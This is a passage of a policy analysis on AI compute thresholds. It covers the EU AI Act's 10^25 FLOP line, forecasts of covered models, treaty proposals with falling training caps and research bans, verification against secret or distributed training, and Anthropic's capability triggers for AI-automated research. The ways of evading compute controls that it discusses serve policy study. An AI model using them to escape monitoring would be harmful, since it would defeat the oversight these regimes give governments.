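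Most of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26, with reviews twice a year.

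The update was still pending in February 2026. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which matter most for models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

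The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, although amendments had just changed other parts of the Act. The EU's institutions agreed on the Act in December 2023, so the threshold is about three years old. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a much easier procedure than the one California's legislature must follow, but appears not to have done so by early December.

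### Why a fixed line catches more models each year

Algorithmic progress lets capable models slip below a fixed threshold, but growing budgets push other models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models various thresholds will capture by the end of 2028. They worked in three steps:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI. One detailed forecast of chip supply and use implied growth of 3.4 times a year, while training compute had actually grown 6.3 times a year between 2017 and 2023. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a median of 4.1.
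2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to research experiments and to running finished models.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, using Epoch AI's database of notable models.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
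|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| One-tenth of the largest run so far | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

The bottom row shows a frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run. The number of new models it covers hardly changes from year to year, while thresholds fixed at a set number of operations cover more new models every year.

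The reason lies in the third step. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and models in the next tenfold band down used about a tenth of that total. Each model in the lower band used about a tenth as much compute as one in the upper band, so the two bands held roughly the same number of models. If that pattern continues, each tenfold increase in the largest training run adds another band above a fixed threshold, with about as many models as the last. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, this happens about every 20 months.

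A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run always covers models within a factor of ten of that run. The number of models in that range depends on how evenly developers share the available compute, and hardly at all on the total. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, at most one other developer can match it, but if it uses 5%, twenty developers could in theory each train a model of that size.

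These counts are rough guides to the regulator's workload. The database includes only notable models, for example those that cost over $1 million to train or have a million monthly users, so it misses some, especially smaller ones. The forecast also includes models that the Act may not cover, such as those released only in China and perhaps image generators. Erben and colleagues separately forecast the number of models above 10^25 at dates up to August 2026, and their intervals stretched from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for planning a regulator's staffing.

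A count of models also overstates the burden somewhat, since the duties fall on companies. A developer with ten covered models can reuse much of its security and many of its tests across all of them. But the EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission gained its power to demand access to the most advanced models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit stayed that size, the median forecast for 2028 would mean more than four models per employee.

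### Raise it or lower it?

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold so that the regulator could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that a threshold of 10^25 also captures models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk but still take up the regulator's time. The frontier-relative threshold in Kumar and Manning's forecast would capture about as many models as Erben and colleagues wanted.

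A regulator might lower the threshold to keep covering models with a particular ability as algorithms improve. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 had an ability that worried the regulator. Three years later, at the slow rate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, a developer could reproduce that ability with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the regulator instead wanted the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs, and those grew fourfold a year, it would have to raise the threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period. The ratio between the two thresholds grows twelvefold every year and exceeds 1,700 after three years. A single threshold between them would serve neither purpose, so a government that wants to achieve both needs two thresholds.

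The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which clearly favours a threshold that keeps pace with them. Article 51(3)'s mention of algorithmic improvements is therefore a weaker instruction to lower the threshold than it first appears. If better methods help every developer equally, the largest training runs still produce the best models, and matching those models takes more compute each year. Algorithmic progress is a problem for the threshold mainly when it lets some developers reach the frontier with much less compute than others.

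As early as February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the compute threshold. Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP is stronger evidence of this. If the Commission had raised its threshold to 10^26, the presumption would not have covered those models, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission, which has 36 evaluators, could still have designated them individually.

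Erben and colleagues' recommendation of 10^26 looks worse now than it did in 2025. They based it partly on training compute growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though they said the measurements were very uncertain. They also warned that the threshold might have to be lowered if efficiency gains overtook the growth in compute. Compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's later central estimate for efficiency gains is tenfold a year. That estimate has a wide range, but it is no longer safe to assume that compute for the biggest runs will keep growing faster than efficiency.

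A frontier-relative threshold would have missed the same Claude models. If the largest runs use about 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks said in November, a threshold at one-tenth of that is again 10^26. It would also be hard to administer, because the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run in the world, which outsiders can only estimate roughly. Erben and colleagues add that developers could not plan around a threshold that moves without notice, and that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it. A company that trained one very large model could raise the threshold above most of its competitors' models and most of its own.

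Over-capture is a real problem, but a regulator could reduce it by letting old models drop out instead of raising the threshold above efficient new ones. Erben and colleagues mention that a lower threshold might need a condition based on the date of development to avoid capturing older models. The same idea would work at 10^25. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models, a model that has fallen far behind no longer has them, and its developer has a good argument for release from the classification. Article 52 treats such arguments as exceptional and ties them to the first notification, but a routine exit for outdated models would fit the definition better.

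This would not satisfy France and Germany, which are also concerned with new models from smaller firms. Many start-ups can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the Act has no revenue condition like the one in Anthropic's proposal. Adding one might help small developers more than raising the compute threshold.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

In 2024, Sara Hooker argued against fixed compute thresholds, questioning whether compute is a good stand-in for risk and warning that any number written into law could soon be obsolete.

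Heim and Koessler replied the same year that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had misdescribed the existing rules and missed the purpose of a threshold. They argued that a threshold should let regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and make companies spend enough on investigating that risk. They considered capability tests a better guide to risk, but argued that they come too late to decide which models to examine first.

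This defence fits Article 51 well, because a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can rebut the presumption, and a model below the threshold is not guaranteed an exemption. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to the American statutes, where the compute threshold alone decides whether a model is covered.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures, and they accepted that compute is only a crude guide to risk. The two sides still disagreed about whether such a crude measure is worth basing a law on, and how fast it would become a worse guide.

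Events have supported Hooker's view of how quickly thresholds decay. Heim and Koessler suggested that the link between a given threshold and a given level of risk might weaken "gradually rather than abruptly". Within months, the first reasoning models improved on some tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. In their 2025 study, Erben, Heim and colleagues say that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

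Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute is also outdated. In 2024, apart from one small robotics model, they knew of no model whose fine-tuning used more than about 14% as much compute as its pre-training. DeepSeek then used roughly 20% of R1's compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have foreseen this change a year earlier, and they recommend counting all computation that directly updates the finished model's parameters.

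Heim and Koessler's main claim, that compute is the best available first filter, has held up better. Regulators still have no other measure they can check before a model exists. Compute has become a poor way to rank the leading models, but a filter only needs to separate models worth testing from the thousands that are not. No model known to have used less than 10^25 FLOP led the field in 2026, although McCandlish's remarks leave open the possibility that a model below that level did. A filter set at 10^26 FLOP was already missing important models.

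But the defence depended on regulators keeping the number up to date. The Commission has the power to do so, an explicit instruction to consider algorithmic progress and a study recommending two reviews a year, yet the threshold has not changed since 2023. Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds also applies to one that regulators can change but don't. The delay has done less damage in Europe than it might have, partly because the Commission did not take the advice to raise the threshold to 10^26.

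## Proposed treaties with a training cap that falls over time

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI model. He wanted governments to keep lowering the ceiling as training algorithms became more efficient, with no exemptions, even for their own militaries. An open letter had just asked AI companies for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little.

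Unlike the thresholds in California and the European Union, Yudkowsky's ceiling would ban training runs above it. The ceiling has to fall as methods improve, and each reduction would outlaw smaller runs, which are harder to find.

### Choosing and revising the number

Biden's executive order of October 2023 prompted a milder proposal for reporting thresholds that adjust for efficiency. A regulator would choose a capability level that worried it and estimate how much compute standard methods need to reach that level, say 10^26 FLOP. Companies would have to report any model trained with more than that, and any model that reached the same level with less by using better methods. As those methods became standard, the regulator would lower the threshold.

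Critics replied that complicated rules are harder to enforce, and this one depends on predicting what a new model will be able to do. They also made a good argument that a reporting rule doesn't need the adjustment, because it should simply catch the most powerful models of the day. They doubted that any training cap could do more than slow AI down during a long prohibition unless governments also restricted chip production.

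*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that a panel of experts track a broad set of capability tests to decide how far to lower the cap. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model needed, the panel lowers the cap. Because the panel reacts to progress that has already happened, the cap needs a safety margin to cover progress between meetings. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the panel meets annually, it must set the cap at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model needs on the day of the meeting. If it meets monthly, a margin of about 1.2 times would be enough.

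Proposals also differ widely on the initial cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) recommends a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, noting that the vast majority of AI development uses far less. Two of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP. One of them, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), also closes a loophole by counting a larger model's training compute toward the total of any model distilled from it.

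Raising a training cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP has the same effect as more than six years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or three years if it grows tenfold each year. A treaty that started with the higher cap would therefore immediately allow AI capabilities that the lower cap would allow only after those years of progress.

### A draft agreement between the United States and China

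A team at MIRI has written a full treaty text of fifteen articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. People could go on using existing models. New training would fall under these rules:

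| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data in advance, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
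| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The last rule covers models that are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take those copies back, but they could stop people from improving them substantially.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a strong model of the time that took about 3 × 10^24. They expected models trained below the cap with 2025 algorithms to be safe, and they wanted a margin for algorithmic progress. They call their numbers guesses, and algorithms have improved since. To permit only what 10^24 FLOP could produce in August 2025, the cap would now have to be about 2.3 × 10^23 if efficiency has improved threefold a year,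 or 5 × 10^22 if it has improved tenfold a year.

The proposals cite the 150-kiloton test limit as a precedent for numerical caps, but warn that precedents show only that governments can adopt such a measure. Because the nuclear limit never had to change, it is a weak precedent for a cap that must keep falling.

Enforcement depends on finding the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. The countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward, which partly addresses the critics' objection about chip production.

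Smaller clusters could stay where they were. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format, would take about a week to reach the monitored level of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

### How long the cap can keep falling

To hold capability where it stood when the cap took effect, the coalition must lower the cap each year by the same factor g by which the compute needed for a given capability falls. The table shows how long a cap that starts at 10^24 operations takes to reach each lower level, and how many chips a violator would need to finish a training run at that level in 90 days. The chip counts assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

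| Cap in FLOP | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Start | Start | Start | 322 |
| 10^23 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 6.7 months | 33 |
| 10^22 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13.5 months | 4 |
| 10^21 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months | 1 |

With a cap of 10^22 FLOP, a violator would need only one chip. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chip would reach the cap in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about nine and a half months.

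The schedule becomes hard to enforce well before that. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hundred chips can perform about 3 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. The cap falls to that level after 13 months at g = 3 and after six months at g = 10.

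The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall. At the same speed, 16 chips perform 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, and a cap that falls threefold a year would reach that level after about 18 months. If the coalition lowered the 16-chip limit at the same rate as the cap, the limit would reach a single chip in two and a half years at g = 3, or 14 months at g = 10. Inspectors would then have to account for every such chip in private hands.

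This makes 10^22 a rough lower bound for the schedule. If the cap fell below that, governments would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The cap might not have to fall quite as fast as in the table, because some methods save less compute on small runs than on large ones. The bound could also shift because chips keep getting faster, which lets a violator use fewer of them. The table does not include this effect.

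### Who would lower it

The draft gives day-to-day control to a technical body headed by a director-general. An executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, sits above it. The technical body can propose new thresholds, which either country can veto. When waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council agrees to keep it.

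Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against political pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes a cap that has become too high harder to lower. If the two countries disagree about how fast algorithms are improving, the old cap stays in force and allows more capable models every month as algorithms improve. One country can therefore loosen the agreement by refusing to lower the cap. It may do so in good faith, since published estimates of g range from 3 to 60.

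Experience with other limits is discouraging for these proposals. Governments never adopted any of the proposed nuclear test limits between 150 kilotons and zero. The European Commission has not changed its compute threshold, although it can do so without a new law.

The drafters could reduce the risk of deadlock by writing the reductions into the treaty, so that the cap would fall on fixed dates unless both countries agreed to stop it. However, negotiators would have to choose the rate in advance. If they planned for a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and the real gain was tenfold, the cap would be 11 times too high after two years. The director-general's emergency power could still help correct such errors, but it would need to last much longer than thirty days.

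### Why the plans also limit research

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines what could make a regime based on this draft unworkable. His two conditions for a working cap are that advanced models need large, monitored clusters and that models trained below the cap are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress undermines both. A government can restore the second condition for a while by lowering the cap, but this does not restore the first, because a lower legal limit does not increase the number of chips an illegal run needs.

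Distributed training could also violate the first condition, because a developer might spread one large run over many sites, each small enough to escape registration. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make large models harder to train on them. The MIRI draft includes such a limit.

Barnett sorts fifteen developments by how hard they would be to undo. He rates a country's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, his worst rating. That rating is reasonable, because a new government can let inspectors in and police can seize smuggled chips, but nobody can make thousands of researchers forget a method. A coalition that starts five years late would have to deal with every method discovered in those years.

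He concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The arithmetic supports this conclusion. If research limits cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a cap takes more than 11 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, instead of 4.2. Governments could gain more time this way than by lowering the cap another step, which would also require them to search for smaller clusters.

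Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress. Steady progress would give the coalition some warning that its cap was becoming too high, but an invention like the transformer might give none. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

Their draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
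- ways to train models outside monitored facilities or to evade the compute thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would decide which of this work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

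### How much compute new methods take

Governments might hope to avoid policing researchers by denying them the chips for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how well this would have worked in the past. He identified 36 innovations used in pre-training two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the information was available, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each innovation, and estimated the speed of the hardware.

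Some of the most important ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. One modern chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model over many chips, on machines with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 50 H100s.

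Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. If each research group had been allowed only the compute used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, about half would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100s per group gave a similar result. These caps restrict a group's total compute or hardware, which is stricter than limiting the size of each training run.

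Eight H100s is also half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, so about half of the innovations could have come from clusters that inspectors would have had no reason to visit.

The study may understate or overstate how much a cap would have slowed research. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and the larger runs that later showed which ideas worked at scale. For example, researchers needed little compute to invent the transformer but much more to learn how valuable it was. A cap might therefore have done more harm to research than the figures suggest. But researchers with little compute would have used it more carefully and looked for ideas they could test with small experiments. Barnett expects this to make caps less effective than his estimates imply.

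The count also gives every innovation equal weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributed most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to the transformer and to Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to data. A cap that blocked half of the innovations but not the transformer might have prevented much less than half of the progress.

Research is using more compute, which may make a future cap more effective. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation of this kind would take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But the study covers only pre-training, and a lot of recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and better data. The study is therefore good evidence that compute caps would not have stopped past research, but much weaker evidence about how much they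 would slow research now.

### Policing researchers

If compute caps cannot stop new methods, a long prohibition has to restrict what people study. This is the least attractive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

The restrictions would affect far more than a few AI companies. The draft exempts specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as they do not advance general abilities, but many applications now depend on general-purpose models. The limits on chip design and manufacturing would also affect people who use the same hardware for other work. Safety research would be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers made them better behaved but also much more useful, so a rule against making models more useful could have prevented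 the improvement in behaviour.

American law offers some precedent for such restrictions, since it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when private researchers produce it. Whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech remains unsettled. The main case was against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on teaching certain kinds of machine learning would raise the same question for a much larger field.

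Verification looks easier if only a few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think the critical group numbers in the hundreds. A government that recruited many of them for a secret project would probably attract attention. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and some important work, such as the transformer, has needed only modest hardware. The drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an alternative approach.

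AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about verification. It proposes inspectors who work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them about their projects and examine the hardware. This should make it hard to hide a forbidden project inside a declared site. Inspectors would be less help with secret sites, or with classified state programmes they may not enter. Barnett points out that such sites are a problem even when a country is honest, because it still has to convince its rivals that they contain no forbidden programme.

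The MIRI draft would allow surprise inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed unanimously. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory. Each would keep gathering intelligence about the other, and informants could ask for asylum abroad. Intelligence and informants are probably stronger safeguards against the two leading powers than inspections.

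AI models that do research are a more serious threat to these controls. Government interviews with researchers do little to stop a company or state from running thousands of copies of a model that looks for better algorithms. Barnett expects restrictions on people to become far less effective once models can automate this research.

Scher and colleagues' draft is out of date in its judgement that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI development much. METR tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish expects that capabilities could improve even faster as AI takes over more algorithmic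 research, without training runs growing much.

Defenders can reply that automated researchers also need chips. If nearly all chips are in declared facilities, inspectors can restrict what models do there and, as a last resort, switch the machines off. Such a treaty would be much more intrusive than one that only requires checks for large training runs, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary use of the same model. A finished model can also run on a handful of chips, so an unregistered cluster could do research without hiring anyone, though with far fewer automated researchers than a big company could run.

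### How much time a cap could buy

Scher and colleagues want the cap to last only until researchers have learned to make superintelligent AI safe. They think that even five years could reduce the danger substantially, though that might not be enough.

The time gained depends on how much compute a dangerous model would need today. Nobody knows this, but suppose it is 10^27 FLOP. If governments can enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP and no lower, algorithms must improve a thousandfold before a dangerous model can be trained under the cap, compared with a hundred-thousandfold if governments can follow the falling schedule to 10^22.

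| Yearly gain | Time bought by a fixed cap of 10^24 | Time bought if the cap can fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 years | 28 years |
| 3 | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 60 | 20 months | 34 months |

Lowering the cap over time adds two-thirds to the time before a dangerous model can be trained under it, at any rate of algorithmic progress, but it requires governments to find ever smaller clusters. Slowing research from a threefold to a 1.5-fold yearly gain would add more time, if governments could manage it. If a dangerous model needs only 10^25 FLOP today, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP delays it by just two years at a threefold yearly gain (g = 3) and one year at a tenfold gain (g = 10).

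The table also supports starting early, because each year of delay at g = 10 uses up a factor of ten that a later treaty cannot recover. Barnett adds that there may be no clear warning before it is too late, since nobody can yet tell which capabilities a model will have before training it. Critics who think the danger is remote or exaggerated are suspicious of this argument because it would justify restrictions at almost any time. Being unable to predict capabilities is a reason for a safety margin, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is or how much research a government should give up to avoid it.

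### Public algorithms and monitored chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a different deal, called Plan A. Like the MIRI draft, it is an arms control agreement between the United States and China. As *total research transparency would be nice* describes it, the two countries would jointly regulate advanced AI so that neither had to worry about the other racing ahead. In a July 2026 podcast interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presented the plan as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

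The plans differ in how they treat AI research. *ai 2040 transparency plan* compares four arrangements, from sharing all AI research to banning any research that needs a lot of compute. The ban resembles MIRI's proposal, and inspectors could enforce it without seeing anyone's algorithms. The plan currently recommends sharing all research, under which developers could go on training new models and outsiders could judge in detail whether a company's safety claims were justified.

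The drawback of sharing algorithms is that secret projects get them too. The plan's supporters reply in *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute does not. In their scenario, the coalition expands its monitored computing power while heavily limiting algorithmic progress, so a secret project would know the same methods but have far fewer chips. Plan A therefore needs a large compute lead over secret projects, whereas the MIRI draft needs a low cap on training compute and very little algorithmic progress.

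A secret project could still be large. A commenter on the plan cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not adjusted for the chance of detection. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips working together on one run could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. A cap on training runs would hardly constrain such a project, and its rivals would have to find it or stay well ahead of it.

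McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP makes such treaties harder to enforce. The commenter backslashN called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and argued that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they weren't already. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that matching Anthropic's strongest public models would still take at least 10^26 FLOP.

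Nesov's point matters for small clusters, because sixteen H100s would need almost 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. McCandlish's figures therefore do not mean that anyone with an unregistered cluster could train today's best models. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in less than a year, and after another tenfold gain in efficiency it could train an equally capable model in about a month. Plan A would share the methods behind such a gain with everyone, while the MIRI draft would try to stop anyone from discovering them.

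## Triggers tied to what a model can do

A capability trigger applies to any model with a specified ability, however little compute the developer used to train it. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens compute thresholds but not capability triggers. AI companies have included such triggers in their voluntary safety policies since 2023, and some people now want them in law.

Setting one up takes four steps, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates:

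1. Name a dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Choose a test. Nobody can try the real thing, so testers use substitutes, such as difficult questions about laboratory work.
3. Set a passing score, or decide who will judge the results.
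4. Attach a duty. For this threshold, Anthropic runs software that blocks dangerous requests, vets the users it exempts from blocking, and protects the model's parameters from theft.

The middle steps are the difficult ones. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's early rule on effective compute

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to re-evaluate its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months in any case. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, so a fourfold rise takes a little under seven months.

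The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer. The tests were supposed to flag a model when it had only one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged would face another test after a fourfold rise in effective compute, when it would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

This was a sensible design, but Anthropic could not carry it out. According to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), a review had found by October 2024 that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that no available technique could predict it with confidence. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. One round of testing finished three days late, and the company extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to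 rush.

The buffer would also have been too small for the first reasoning models, whose tenfold gain on some tests exceeded the whole sixfold margin.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to do alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

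### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much judgement a trigger can require. The company considers it met if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which means that:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate
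- automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips
- continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration

To count as doubled, the rate of progress has to be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a year of ordinary progress triples both compute and efficiency, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double the rate, it rises 81-fold in a year.

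Progress does not necessarily speed up as much as researchers' output does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. In its August risk report, it estimated that progress itself had sped up by less than a factor of two.

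*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, the evaluator that reviewed the confidential version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold rise in effective compute, while a factor of 2 gives an 81-fold rise. Benchmarks cannot distinguish the two. METR's later estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which would correspond to a rise of between 27-fold and 470-fold.

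METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. Tests of individual tasks could not settle the question, because models were getting nearly everything right on Anthropic's best tests, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

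On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment of its new Mythos 5.2 model, saying it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, the company said that the threshold had been met, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

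A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark score appears only after the research that produced the model, so a company that waits for an observed doubling applies its safeguards late. Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added in a November amendment that this had already happened.

However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw some forecasts but could not publish them, and it says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

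Anthropic therefore had to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. It also had to decide how much of the difference came from automation and make predictions about models that did not yet exist. It made all of these judgements itself. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, interprets the rules and makes the final decision on risk reports with the chief executive. They then inform the board and a separate trust. A report needs approval from the board and trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

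The duties are substantial. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also promises ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and risk reports with outside review. Crossing the threshold does not oblige the company to slow or pause development, though it says it remains free to pause.

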